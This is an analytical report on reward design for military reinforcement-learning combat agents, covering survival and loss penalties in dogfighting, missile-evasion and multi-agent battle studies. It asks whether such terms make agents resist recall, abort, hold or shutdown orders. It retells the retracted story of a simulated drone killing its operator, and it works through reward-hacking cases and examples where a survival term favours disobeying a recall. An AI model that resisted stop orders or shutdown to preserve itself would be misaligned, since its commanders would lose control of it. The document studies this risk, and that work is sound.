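# Rewards for platform survival in military AI, and whether the trained agents accept orders to stop

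## Combat agents, their rewards and the orders that stop them

Combat agents are programs that choose the manoeuvres and shots of an aircraft, a vehicle or a group of units in a fight. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score, and learns to favour the actions that raised it. Designers often deduct points when the agent's own aircraft is hit or destroyed, so that the agent learns to avoid being shot down. It is less obvious how this penalty affects the agent's behaviour when a human commander calls the aircraft home, tells it to break off an attack or switches it off.

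The best-known account of a combat drone defying its operator describes an event that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. Training rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike and sometimes refused permission. *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, a report by the defence news site TWZ, quotes Hamilton's explanation that the drone killed the operator because "it got its points by killing that threat". In his account, the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

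By 2 June Hamilton had told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish who had devised the thought experiment. Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is not evidence about trained agents, but it clearly illustrates one mechanism, which people who retell the story tend to get wrong.

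The imagined drone resists because it earns points for destroying missile sites. The story mentions no reward for returning and no penalty for being lost. A no-go order deprives the drone of points because a missile site left standing earns none, and this would be equally true of an expendable drone. A penalty for losing the aircraft might even have helped the operator, because attacking a missile site is dangerous and a no-go spares the aircraft that danger. The same penalty would have worked against an order to circle within range of the missiles. TWZ also asked why anyone would discourage attacks on friendly forces by deducting points when geofencing, for instance, could rule them out altogether. That is a fair question about any scheme that relies on the reward alone for obedience.

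### How points become tactics

In a simple example, a blue aircraft is trained in simulated dogfights against a red one. Once a second, the software reads blue's speed and height and red's position and heading, then sets blue's controls. The rule that turns those readings into control settings is called the policy. It is now usually a neural network whose internal numbers start out random. After each step, the simulator issues a reward, a single number that might be 100 for shooting red down and zero otherwise. An episode is one fight, from the starting positions to a kill, a loss or a time limit. Over many thousands of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

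The quantity that training pushes up is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a kill ten seconds away adds about 90 points to the return and a kill a minute away adds about 55, so the trained policy will tend to prefer the quick kill. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treat the end of an episode as a state that gives zero reward from then on. How much an ending raises or lowers the return therefore depends on the reward blue would have collected had the fight continued.

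A policy that starts out random almost never shoots anything down, so it almost never earns the 100 points and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Designers get round this with reward shaping, which adds small, frequent rewards for behaviour that leads towards a kill, such as a tenth of a point for every second in which blue's nose points at red. These rewards must not add up to more than the reward for a kill. At a tenth of a point per second, trailing red for the whole engagement earns at most 10 points, but at two points per second it earns up to 200, and training will favour an aircraft that stays behind its opponent and never fires.

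A survival term, or asset-preservation term, is any part of the reward that gives an agent points for keeping its own platform or units intact, or deducts points for damage or loss. One common form is the loss penalty, applied when the platform is hit or destroyed. Suppose blue can press an attack that, after twenty seconds, ends in a kill seven times out of ten and in blue's own destruction the other three. It could also turn away and score nothing. With no loss penalty, the attack is worth just under 60 points. With a penalty of 100, it is worth about 33, so blue should still attack. With a penalty above roughly 233, the attack has negative value, and the policy with the highest return is to turn away. The loss penalty therefore sets how many kills one aircraft is worth, and in this fight blue should turn away once that number exceeds about two and a third.

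The alive bonus is another form of survival term, paid at every time step in which the platform still exists. One point per second comes to about 45 points over a minute of flying, regardless of what blue does in that time. Both forms discourage getting shot down, but they treat a safe landing differently. An aircraft that has landed can no longer incur the loss penalty, but if the simulator ends the episode at touchdown, the alive bonus stops just as it would after a crash. Published reward formulas contain both kinds of term, in very different sizes.

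Rewards are normally calculated only during training. An aircraft in service runs the finished policy without keeping a score, so a survival term in the reward can affect how it responds to an order only through behavior the policy learned in training.

### Four ways of telling an aircraft to stop

"Stop order" here covers four commands. A recall sends the aircraft out of the fight and back to base. An abort breaks off an attack while the aircraft stays on its mission. A hold keeps the aircraft in place without engaging, possibly under enemy fire. An order to deactivate ends the system's operation by powering it down, ditching it or making it destroy itself.

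Military radio language divides these orders differently. *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, the US forces' glossary of standard calls, defines ABORT as "cease action/attack/event/mission", which covers both an aircraft that skips one shot and one that gives up the whole sortie. Its nearest call to a hold is ANCHOR, an instruction to orbit a point, and the definition doesn't specify whether the aircraft may fire while it does so. The finer division matters for survival terms because the four orders affect the aircraft's chances of survival differently. A recall usually takes blue away from red's guns, although the turn itself may expose its tail, while a hold can leave it in front of them. A loss penalty applies to self-destruction unless the designers make an exception.

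For an acceptance test, we can define resistance purely as behaviour, as a measurable tendency to obey a stop order less often, later or less fully than the specification requires. This avoids arguing about what a drone can want, which Hamilton's version of the story invites by describing the system as "realizing" that the operator was in its way. Suppose the specification requires a turn towards home within five seconds of a recall, in 99 trials out of 100. An aircraft shows resistance if it turns in only 90 of them, if it always turns but takes nine seconds, or if it turns promptly but fires a last missile on the way out.

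This definition deliberately excludes causes. An aircraft might ignore a recall because leaving the fight reduced its reward in training, or because recalls were rare in training and the policy has no consistent response to them. Its commander has the same problem either way. Attributing the behavior to the survival term requires comparing the agent with one trained the same way but without that term.

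### Why anyone would pay a drone to survive

One option is to drop the survival term. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has long written on the ethics of armed robots, gave the best-known argument for dropping it or giving it little weight. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that autonomous armed vehicles do not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all". Soldiers who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may die if they wait to find out, which pushes them towards shooting early. A machine that waits puts only hardware at risk, so it can hold its fire until the identification is certain, taking on a danger that would otherwise fall on a civilian. A commander can also sacrifice it without reservation.

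Arkin's concern is civilian casualties rather than obedience, but his reasoning also applies to an order to hold fire while under attack. An agent that earns no points for survival loses none by obeying. However, taking out the survival term removes only one of the reasons to shoot early. Hamilton's imaginary drone had no survival term and still showed no restraint. The argument also assumes that the owner can accept losing the machine.

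Some weapons are cheap enough that their owner can plainly afford to lose them. Defense News (2026) reports that LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that US forces first used in combat in the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, costs around $35,000. It is meant to be destroyed at the target, so a designer would have reason to penalise only its loss on the way there.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly alongside its fighters, cost far more than LUCAS drones. Their exact price is classified, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, put it at no more than a third of an F-35's, or under about $30 million, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. At $30 million, one CCA would cost as much as about 850 LUCAS drones. Even the Valkyrie, a cheaper reusable drone made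 by Kratos, now costs $6 million to $8 million before certain mission systems are added, Trevithick (2026) reports in *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*.

The Air Force expects to get most of these aircraft back. In 2023 Major General Scott Jobe, then in charge of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, called it a "common misconception" that CCAs would be attritable, meaning cheap enough that their owner accepts losing them after some number of missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner* reported that he was considering service lives of 5, 10 or 15 years. Mark Gunzinger, a retired colonel who studies CCA logistics at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank, expects a much shorter life. He described a recoverable aircraft that "might fly 10, 15, or 20 sorties" and that ground crews could push off the runway if it broke down in mid-campaign, according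 to TWZ's *USAF Wants Collaborative Aircraft Fleet To Stress Parts Commonality For Forward Operations*. Survival is valuable even on his figures, because a $30 million aircraft that lasts 20 sorties uses up $1.5 million of airframe on each, and one that lasts 10 uses up $3 million.

Fleet size matters as well as price. The first contracts cover at least 150 CCAs by the end of the decade, although Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reports that the Air Force has since raised its plans. If each of 150 aircraft flew once a day and one sortie in a hundred ended in a loss, half the fleet would be lost in about ten weeks. At one loss in twenty sorties, it would take about two weeks. Such losses would give an air force good reason to want agents that protect their aircraft.

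The case for penalizing the loss of an aircraft may weaken as prices fall. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink has said he would like the next batch of CCAs to cost perhaps half as much as the first. Industry officials interviewed for *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025) said this would buy something closer to a reusable cruise missile, and one warned that CCAs without enough stealth to survive would be "expensive cannon fodder". A cheaper aircraft justifies a smaller loss penalty, but the penalty should stay above zero as long as the plan is to fly the aircraft again.

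Air Force planners want the commander to decide at the start of each mission whether the aircraft has to come back, according to TWZ's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative*. But designers set the loss penalty during training, perhaps months earlier, and it fixes how much the aircraft's survival is worth relative to the agent's other goals. Designers could make the aircraft's value one of the policy's inputs, or train separate policies for different kinds of mission. If they do neither, an aircraft trained to preserve itself may be sent on a mission where the commander is willing to lose it.

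Designers therefore have a real reason to put survival terms into these agents' rewards. It remains to be determined whether such a term, in the forms and sizes that designers use, makes an agent resist a recall, an abort, a hold or a deactivation, and whether a buyer could find this out before accepting the system. The second question bears on the Air Force's choice of mission software for its CCAs, which it plans to make in the summer of 2027. It buys the aircraft and the software under separate contracts, and in June 2026 it kept three software suppliers, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, in the competition, from which it will choose one. A buyer in that position can watch a policy fight as often as it likes, but it may never see the reward function used to train it, and a fight in which nobody orders the aircraft to stop doesn't show how it would respond to such an order.

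## Survival terms in dogfighting and missile-evasion agents

Lockheed Martin built PHANG-MAN to fly a simulated F-16 and entered it in the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran this contest of simulated close-range gun fights in 2019 and 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) sets out the agent's reward functions in unusual detail, term by term, and lists the quantities that the agent could observe.

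### The price of being hit

Two aircraft fought for at most 300 seconds. Each damaged the other whenever its nose pointed within one degree of its opponent from 500 to 3,000 feet away, and it did the most damage at the closest distances. Pope and colleagues call this position a gun snap, although the simulator fired no shots. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet.

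The contest software came with a reward of its own, which counted only the damage an agent dealt. Under that reward a hit on the agent's own aircraft cost nothing directly, though an aircraft that has lost the fight can do no more damage. Lockheed's engineers found the signal too rare to learn from. They wrote their own rewards, and in doing so they added a charge for coming under the opponent's gun. Simplified a little, the two gun terms for a blue agent fighting a red opponent are:

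reward for aiming = +β × R(d), while blue's nose points within about 1° of red

penalty for exposure = −β × R′(d), while red's nose points within about 2° of blue

Here d is the distance between the aircraft, and β sets the size of the term. The range factors R and R′ are close to 1 at the distances where the term applies and close to 0 elsewhere. The printed formula has a minus sign before the penalty and a negative β. These cancel, so the formula would reward the agent for flying into the opponent's sights. The accompanying description calls the term a penalty, so the extra minus sign is almost certainly a mistake.

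PHANG-MAN has two layers. In one, three policies can fly the aircraft, issuing commands 50 times a second. The "control zone" policy manoeuvres to get behind the opponent, and the other two, a conservative and an aggressive shooter, concentrate on gun snaps. In the other layer, a fourth network, the policy selector, chooses ten times a second which of the three flies. Engineers trained each of the four on its own reward, and all four rewards include the penalty for exposure. β is 3 for both gun terms in the control zone policy and the conservative shooter, and 5 for both in the selector. The aggressive shooter's factors depend on distance. The factor for aiming rises from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, and the factor for exposure rises from 2 at 4,100 feet to 4 at 400 feet.

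The aggressive shooter's penalty is about as large as its reward, as in the other policies, so its survival term is not weak. It differs mainly in that close shots count for more than distant ones in both the reward and the penalty. Pope and colleagues describe the conservative shooter as the more determined evader because it avoids the opponent's gun equally at every distance.

However, the reward for aiming applies between roughly 1,000 and 2,900 feet, while the penalty for exposure applies between roughly 400 and 4,100 feet. The table gives both terms, calculated from the formulas, for two aircraft flying nose to nose.

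| Distance | Conservative shooter | Aggressive shooter | Policy selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 ft | 0 / −2.9 | 0 / −2.2 | 0 / −4.8 |
| 2,000 ft | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.9 / −3.1 | +5.0 / −5.0 |
| 700 ft | 0 / −3.0 | 0 / −3.8 | 0 / −5.0 |

At 2,000 feet the terms roughly cancel. At 3,500 feet the opponent's gun is out of range, but the agent already receives nearly the full penalty, so it learns to get out of the line of fire early. The bottom row is odd because at 700 feet both guns do close to their maximum damage, yet the agent gets almost no reward for aiming and the full penalty for exposure.

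Another term subtracts up to 4 points when the aircraft flies too low. This is also a survival term, because an aircraft that drops below the altitude floor loses the fight.

### From the formula to the fight

PHANG-MAN finished second in the contest and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none. It lost the final to an agent from Heron Systems, a Maryland company. Pope and colleagues report that in most fights of the final, PHANG-MAN did not survive the first head-on exchange and Heron's agent finished with little health left. PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more gun snaps but from further away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off its attack and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

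Pope and colleagues suspect that two of their own training choices are responsible. When training the shooters, they multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to prolong the fights and collect more examples of gun snaps, and in a long fight an agent benefits from setting up the next pass. They also left the opponent's health out of the agent's observations, so the policy could not adjust when one more hit would win.

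The published formulas suggest a more direct cause. At 800 feet the reward for aiming has fallen to about 2 per cent of its full value, while the penalty for exposure has not fallen at all, so an agent at that distance should turn away. Pope and colleagues offer their explanation as a suspicion and report no retraining experiment that would decide between the two. Even if the formulas are responsible, it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the survival term, because the lost reward and the full penalty both favour turning away. The habit also complicates testing, because an aircraft ordered to abort at 700 feet would already be about to turn away, and its prompt compliance would be very little evidence that it accepts orders.

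The win rates do not isolate the effect of the survival term either, because all thirteen versions of the agent in this evaluation, and all three opponents, carried the penalty for exposure. Between versions, engineers also changed the team of policies, the length of training, the starting positions and the rounding of numbers, often several at once. Agent 9b, the version Lockheed entered in the final event, fought each opponent 100 times. It won 64 fights and lost 15 against an early PHANG-MAN, won 62 and lost 26 against the conservative shooter flying alone, and won 65 and lost 16 against the aggressive shooter. The rest were draws.

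Version 10 comes closest to a test of the reward, because its selector had only the two gun terms. It won 91 more of the 300 fights than it lost, compared with 134 more for agent 9b. But version 10 dropped the terms for pointing at the opponent and staying off the floor, and kept the exposure penalty. Isolating the penalty's effect would require training a copy with its β set to zero and everything else unchanged.

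Heron's agent looks like the missing comparison. The Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative newsroom, called its strategy "hyper-aggressive" and counted 213 kills and 16 losses against other software. The agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and swerved at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. During training, Air Force and Navy pilots are normally not allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The agent then beat a human F-16 pilot, who never fired a shot, five times in a row.

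According to the same article, the system "isn't constrained by self-preservation instincts". This is a reporter's interpretation of the tactics, and the article does not describe Heron's reward. Heron may have trained on the contest's reward, which counted damage dealt, or added penalties as Lockheed did.

A buyer can't conclude from seeing an agent fly straight at the enemy that its reward had no survival term, or from seeing it act cautiously that the term was large. With 213 kills to 16 losses, the head-on attack was worth making unless losing one aircraft counted for more than about 13 kills. An agent with a heavy loss penalty could have learned the same attack, provided it shot accurately enough to win the exchange.

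### How many kills an aircraft is worth

Later designers have set very different penalties for losing an aircraft. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated fighters on a flat map. The Swiss defence procurement agency, armasuisse, was involved in the work. An agent earned between 1 and 2 points for a kill and lost 2 for being shot down by the enemy or for shooting down a friend. The researchers wanted failures to outweigh successes, so that an agent would not gain overall from a kill followed by a loss, but a 2-point kill and a loss only cancel out. On these figures, an attack is worth making if it succeeds at least half the time when the kill earns 2 points, or at least two times in three when it earns 1.

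*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, introduced realistic flight physics and changed the reward for kills relative to the penalty for losses. An aircraft lost 5 points if it crashed, left the map or was shot down. The policy that carries out attacks earned 1 to 10 points for a kill, with the most for a shot from behind. A 10-point kill therefore offset the loss of two aircraft. If a failed attack meant losing the aircraft, the policy needed a one-in-three chance of success to break even on a 10-point kill, and a five-in-six chance on a 1-point kill.

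The earlier study includes something close to a controlled test of a survival term, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. Under the standard reward, an aircraft that shot down a friend lost 2 points and the victim lost nothing. In a variant, the victim also lost 2 points, which added a penalty for being lost to friendly fire. Over 1,000 evaluation fights with the variant, the agents shot down fewer friends, but they also made slightly fewer kills and more fights ended in draws. Selmonaj and colleagues interpreted this as greater caution and kept the original reward. Because the extra penalty covered only friendly-fire losses, the result is weak evidence of how large an effect a broader survival term would have. It does suggest that agents respond to a loss penalty by fighting less, even when the penalty doesn't cover losses to the enemy.

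In *ACE*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Greco trained two simulated F-16s against each other. Under the main reward, an agent gained 250 points for destroying its opponent and lost the same number for being destroyed. It also gained 30 points for each hit it landed and lost 30 for each hit it took. It lost 5,000 points for leaving the permitted altitude range, which Greco treated as a crash. The formula also includes an alive bonus for each step the aircraft stays out of the low-altitude danger zone, but Greco set it to zero.

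Greco also tried a zero-sum reward, in which one aircraft gains exactly what the other loses. Such a design always includes a survival term, because the opponent's reward for a kill is also the agent's penalty for a loss. A designer cannot remove one and keep the other, which would make it difficult to run an experiment that retrains the agent without its survival term.

A buyer could not tell from the reward how the finished policy fights. In ten evaluation fights with the main reward, Greco found that one of the two aircraft landed 15 shots on average and the other 1.7. Both had learned from the same reward formula, but one had come to dominate the other during training.

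### Agents trained only to survive

Both Swiss designs include a separate escape policy. On the flat map, this policy could still shoot but earned nothing for a kill. Its reward consisted only of penalties for being shot down, hitting a friendly aircraft or leaving the map, so its highest possible total was zero and survival was in effect its whole task. Against the group's strongest fight policy, all its aircraft escaped in more than half of the encounters with up to three aircraft on each side.

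Selmonaj and colleagues had expected that rewarding the agent for keeping its distance would work well, and they compared this with using deductions alone. One variant added 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from an opponent and deducted 0.1 for every step within 6 kilometres. A second variant also took speed into account, adding the points only above 600 knots and deducting them only below 300. Agents trained on deductions alone survived longest in episodes of up to 300 steps, by a small margin. In the evaluation fights, the two variants lost more aircraft, and the one that included speed did worst. Replays showed its aircraft flying off the edge of the map, which the simulator counts as destruction.

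The variants rewarded distance and speed, which are only means to survival, and the replays suggest that the policy learned to collect both rewards in a way that destroyed the aircraft. This is a better explanation than the one from Selmonaj and colleagues, who argue that an agent could collect enough small rewards to end with a positive total even after losing its aircraft. Twenty steps at long range do offset the 2-point penalty for a loss, but a destroyed aircraft stops earning rewards, so the agent still has no reason to get shot down.

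The group's later design avoids part of this problem. Its defend policy earns points when the distance to the enemy grows and loses them when it shrinks, so an aircraft earns nothing more by loitering far away. The loss penalty of 5 stays in place, and an aircraft can gain at most about 1 point per fight by moving away, before discounting.

Missile evasion is the same task with a faster pursuer. In a project called Have Remy, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, to train evasion agents and test them in flight on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomous software. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project's aim to that of the automatic system that has kept Air Force fighters from hitting the ground since 2014, which can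 save a pilot who is short of oxygen. The new software would similarly protect pilots from surface-to-air missiles.

Participants told Aerospace America that Lockheed developed dozens of agents in 2025. The agents first practised in simple simulations whose conditions varied at random, so that real flight would look like one more variation. The best moved on to more accurate simulators. In the last simulator, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the training covered billions of simulated missions. At least five agents then flew on the X-62A during about half a dozen flights over Edwards Air Force Base in California in the autumn of 2025. Lockheed counts more than 100 test points from these flights and describes the agents as its first AI to control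 the X-62A directly. Between tests, its engineers recreated the observed behaviour in simulation and sent out corrected software within hours.

A crew of two flew each takeoff manually. Once airborne, they chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet and pressed a button to start. The agent flew the jet against a simulated missile. When the missile had hit or missed, or when the aircraft exceeded a safety limit, the crew took back the controls and landed or set up another run.

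Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that the agents mostly did what he expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but sometimes flew manoeuvres that he did not recognise as missile evasion. Lieutenant James Wang, who sat in the front seat, called his flight "extremely nauseating". He recalled one run in which the aircraft needed to go left. A pilot would have banked left and pulled, but the agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats in a wide outside turn that ended in a dive.

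Unfamiliar flying of this kind makes obedience harder to test. An observer who expects a recalled aircraft to turn for home as a human pilot would may mark a correct response as a failure, or mistake an evasive manoeuvre for the start of the turn. Scoring where the aircraft ends up and when would be more reliable.

How well the agents protected the aircraft is unclear. The participants stressed that they were testing whether behaviour learned in simulation carried over to real flight, and some scenarios gave the aircraft no chance of escape. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) quotes O.J. Sanchez, who runs Skunk Works, telling reporters that the aircraft acted "to keep the pilot alive and preserve the aircraft". This describes the agents' purpose, but neither that article nor the accounts from Lockheed and Aerospace America give the reward, which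 might have been a loss penalty, credit for the distance by which the missile missed, or something else. Sanchez also said that the pilot "didn't have to do anything". In the flights that Wu described, the crew had picked the scenario and started the agent, so the trials tested an agent already in charge of the aircraft.

Lockheed has since used the X-62A in an attacking role. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent using targeting data from an operational sensor made 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights.

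### Charges for leaving the fight

Some of these rewards contain terms that bear more directly on a recall than the survival term does. Greco deducts points for distance in order "to discourage disengagement". The penalty begins when the aircraft are 5 kilometres apart and grows to 0.6 points per step at 15 kilometres. Greco also deducts 0.08 points at every step to shorten the fight. Ignoring discounting, an agent loses as many points in about 370 steps at 15 kilometres as it does by being destroyed. The distance penalty applies whichever aircraft flew away, because the formula depends only on the distance between them.

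A recall order requires an aircraft to move away from its opponent, which the distance term in Greco's reward penalises. Throughout training, an aircraft that turned away and flew 15 kilometres from its opponent lost points. The survival term, which penalises being destroyed, has the opposite effect, since an aircraft far from the enemy is hard to shoot down. If an agent trained on this reward were slow to leave when recalled, deleting the survival term might make it slower still. The tester would have to remove the distance term to find the cause.

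The penalties for being shot down and for distance may still be connected. An agent can avoid the first by staying out of the fight, and Greco warns that poorly balanced rewards produce "safe orbiting or indecisive chasing". A designer who sees an agent hanging back has reason to penalise retreat, and the survival term would then indirectly work against a recall. This is conjecture, since Greco does not state that the penalty for being shot down prompted the one for distance.

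The boundary penalty in the flat-map design by Selmonaj and colleagues has a similar effect. It deducts 5 points for leaving the map, two and a half times the penalty for being shot down. The edge exists only because the simulation has to stop somewhere, and the researchers set the penalty high because they expected agents to cross it rarely. But if an aircraft's base lies beyond the edge, training has penalized returning to base more heavily than anything else it can do. The later three-dimensional design deducts 5 points for either leaving the map or being shot down.

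### Where an order could enter

A policy can respond to an order only if the order changes something the policy observes. PHANG-MAN observes its own aircraft's position, attitude, speed, acceleration, control-surface settings and fuel, along with the opponent's position and movement. Its observations include no commands, and neither layer of the agent uses the aircraft's own health, which the simulator offered. The low-level policies can move the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The selector can choose among three ways of fighting but has no option to fly home. None of the reward terms concerns an order. Greco's agents are similar. They observe their own flight and, in some versions, the opponent's, they have the same four controls, and their rewards do not depend on obeying anyone.

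The Swiss agents receive commands from another piece of software, a learned commander that chooses whether each aircraft fights or escapes and activates the corresponding policy. On the flat map, the best commander chose escape 12.9 per cent of the time, and its side won 63.7 per cent of the fights. In the three-dimensional version, commanders chose the defend policy 7 per cent of the time in ten-against-ten fights and 4 per cent in three-against-three fights.

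The fight policy cannot resist the command to escape, because the command hands control to another policy. A human with access to the same switch could break off any attack at once, whatever survival term the fight policy was trained with. This would abort the attack but not recall the aircraft, which would stay within the map and try to survive. Neither paper's system includes such a switch for a human. The commander calls off an attack when doing so raised its reward in training. That reward includes a survival term, and the flat-map version adds 0.1 points for choosing escape when an enemy is close behind and pointing at the aircraft.

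*Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) describes an earlier design in which a learned policy takes control of the aircraft as soon as it detects a missile. If the aircraft were under orders to hold its position at that moment, the software would have to determine whether the order or the evasion policy takes priority. A designer could give the operator's order priority, but that choice concerns how the software switches between policies and has little to do with the size of any reward.

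Have Remy relied on the crew to stop the agent. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that test pilots fly aboard the X-62A so that they can disengage the agent. The handovers Wu described came at the end of a run or at a safety limit, and he did not mention a crew calling off an evasion halfway through. A crew that did so would have taken the controls from the agent without asking it to do anything. The Center for Public Integrity does not list the inputs to Heron's agent, but the contest had no use for a stop order because a fight ended only with a loss or at the time limit.

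Taking control away from a policy can cause problems unrelated to survival. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor on which a human operator switched the learned controller's authority on and off in flight while the controller kept running. The controller's inputs initially included the time since the start of the engagement. Because the controller ran continuously, this time soon exceeded any value reached in training, and the aircraft began to behave unpredictably. The researchers found that the input added nothing to the controller's decisions and removed it.

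## Unit-loss terms in multi-agent battles and wargames

In a duel, the same aircraft earns points for a kill and loses points for being shot down. In a battle between groups, designers have to decide whose reward falls when a unit dies. They can give every unit the combined score of its whole side, or they can score each unit on its own results. This choice determines whether a unit has any reason to risk itself for the others, and it can reverse the effect of a survival term on whether units obey a recall order.

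### A battle with no charge for losses

Much of the research on learned group combat uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a set of small fights built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* with 14 fights, from even matches to six units against 24. Each unit on the learning side acts on what it observes nearby, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy.

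All the units on a side receive the same reward. By default, they earn a point for each point of damage they deal, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, with no direct penalty for their own losses. A second option gives +1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and no other reward.

Two of SMAC's rules matter for stop orders. First, a side loses if any enemy is still alive when time runs out, so a force that withdraws intact misses the win bonus just as a destroyed one does. Second, StarCraft units normally shoot back when attacked, but Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this reflex on the learning side, so whatever a unit does under fire comes from its policy. This would be useful in an experiment on hold orders. The available actions include "stop", but each unit selects it for itself, and nobody outside the battle can order it.

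### The price of an allied unit

SMAC also has an optional setting that charges a side for its losses. Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *UneVEn*, explain how it works. Leaving out the win bonus, the formula is:

reward = damage dealt + 10 × enemy deaths − p × (damage suffered + 10 × own deaths)

The number p sets the penalty for losing an allied unit relative to the reward for killing an enemy one. At 0, there is no penalty. At 0.5, the software's default when the penalty is enabled, the penalty is half the reward, and at 1 the two are equal. Gupta and colleagues remark that a low p puts little weight on a side's own units and that "cautious generals" may want a higher one.

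On most maps, two standard algorithms for training teams, VDN and QMIX, won about as often with the survival term at half weight (p = 0.5) as without it (p = 0). With p at 1, both algorithms and three newer ones failed on many maps, including a fight between two teams of eight marines that is easy under the default reward.

Fighting was still worthwhile under that penalty. UneVEn, the training method Gupta and colleagues propose, did better than the other algorithms on every map they tried with the same reward. They trace the other algorithms' failures to early training, when units still act mostly at random, and illustrate the problem with a small game in which two hunters stand next to their prey. Each hunter can move left, move right or try to catch it. If both try at once, the team earns r points. If only one tries, the team loses p points, where p is now the penalty for a failed catch.

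If the second hunter picks among the three actions at random, trying to catch the prey is worth r/3 − 2p/3 on average to the first hunter. Moving away is worth −p/3, because the second hunter may still try alone and the team shares the penalty. Trying is therefore worse than moving away whenever p is larger than r, and the first hunter learns to stop trying. The second hunter then has even less reason to try. But if the second hunter tried more than half the time, trying would be better for the first hunter no matter how large the penalty was.

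The threshold penalty falls quickly as more units have to act together. In a version with eight hunters, where three had to strike at once to earn 1 point, a penalty of 0.008 was enough to make both VDN and QMIX fail. The same could happen in a battle. A unit that attacks without support usually gets hurt, so the team may give up attacking before it learns what a joint attack is worth. Gupta and colleagues measured win rates in the StarCraft battles, not what the losing units did, so it is unclear whether those units avoided attacking. If they did, it was because they had failed to learn that the reward still favoured attacking.

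### Who pays for a loss

Suppose four blue units face three red ones. Each kill adds 10 points and each loss subtracts 10. If the blue units stay together, they kill one red unit and lose none before the other two escape. If one blue unit goes out alone to draw fire, red destroys it, and the remaining three blue units kill all three red ones.

| | Stay together | Send out a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Team total | +10 | +20 |
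| Decoy's own score | 0 | −10 |

Under a shared reward, every unit receives the team total, so training favours sending the decoy. The training algorithm credits the decoy's last moves with the points that its teammates earn after its death. If each unit is scored separately, the decoy loses 10 points by going out and nothing by staying, so it learns to stay, and the team scores 10 points less. Under the shared reward, the loss penalty would have to exceed 20 points before training favoured keeping the decoy back.

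Timing also matters, because the loss comes before the kills. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) warns that penalties for friendly casualties can mislead an agent in this way, since taking a strategic position may require early losses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two extra kills in the example no longer justify losing the decoy if they come more than about 69 steps after its death. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Boron and Darken in which changing the discount factor altered which principles of war, such as massing forces, the trained units followed.

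A survival term can also discourage a unit from obeying a recall when all units share the penalty for losses. Suppose a commander recalls one of four units under fire. If it stays, it has a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the other three lose one unit between them on average. If it leaves, it is safe, but the others lose two on average. If each unit is penalised 10 points for its own loss only, leaving saves the recalled unit 3 points on average. If every unit is penalised 10 points for any loss, the recalled unit loses an average of 13 points by staying and 20 by leaving. The survival term then favours disobeying the recall, and a larger penalty would favour it more strongly.

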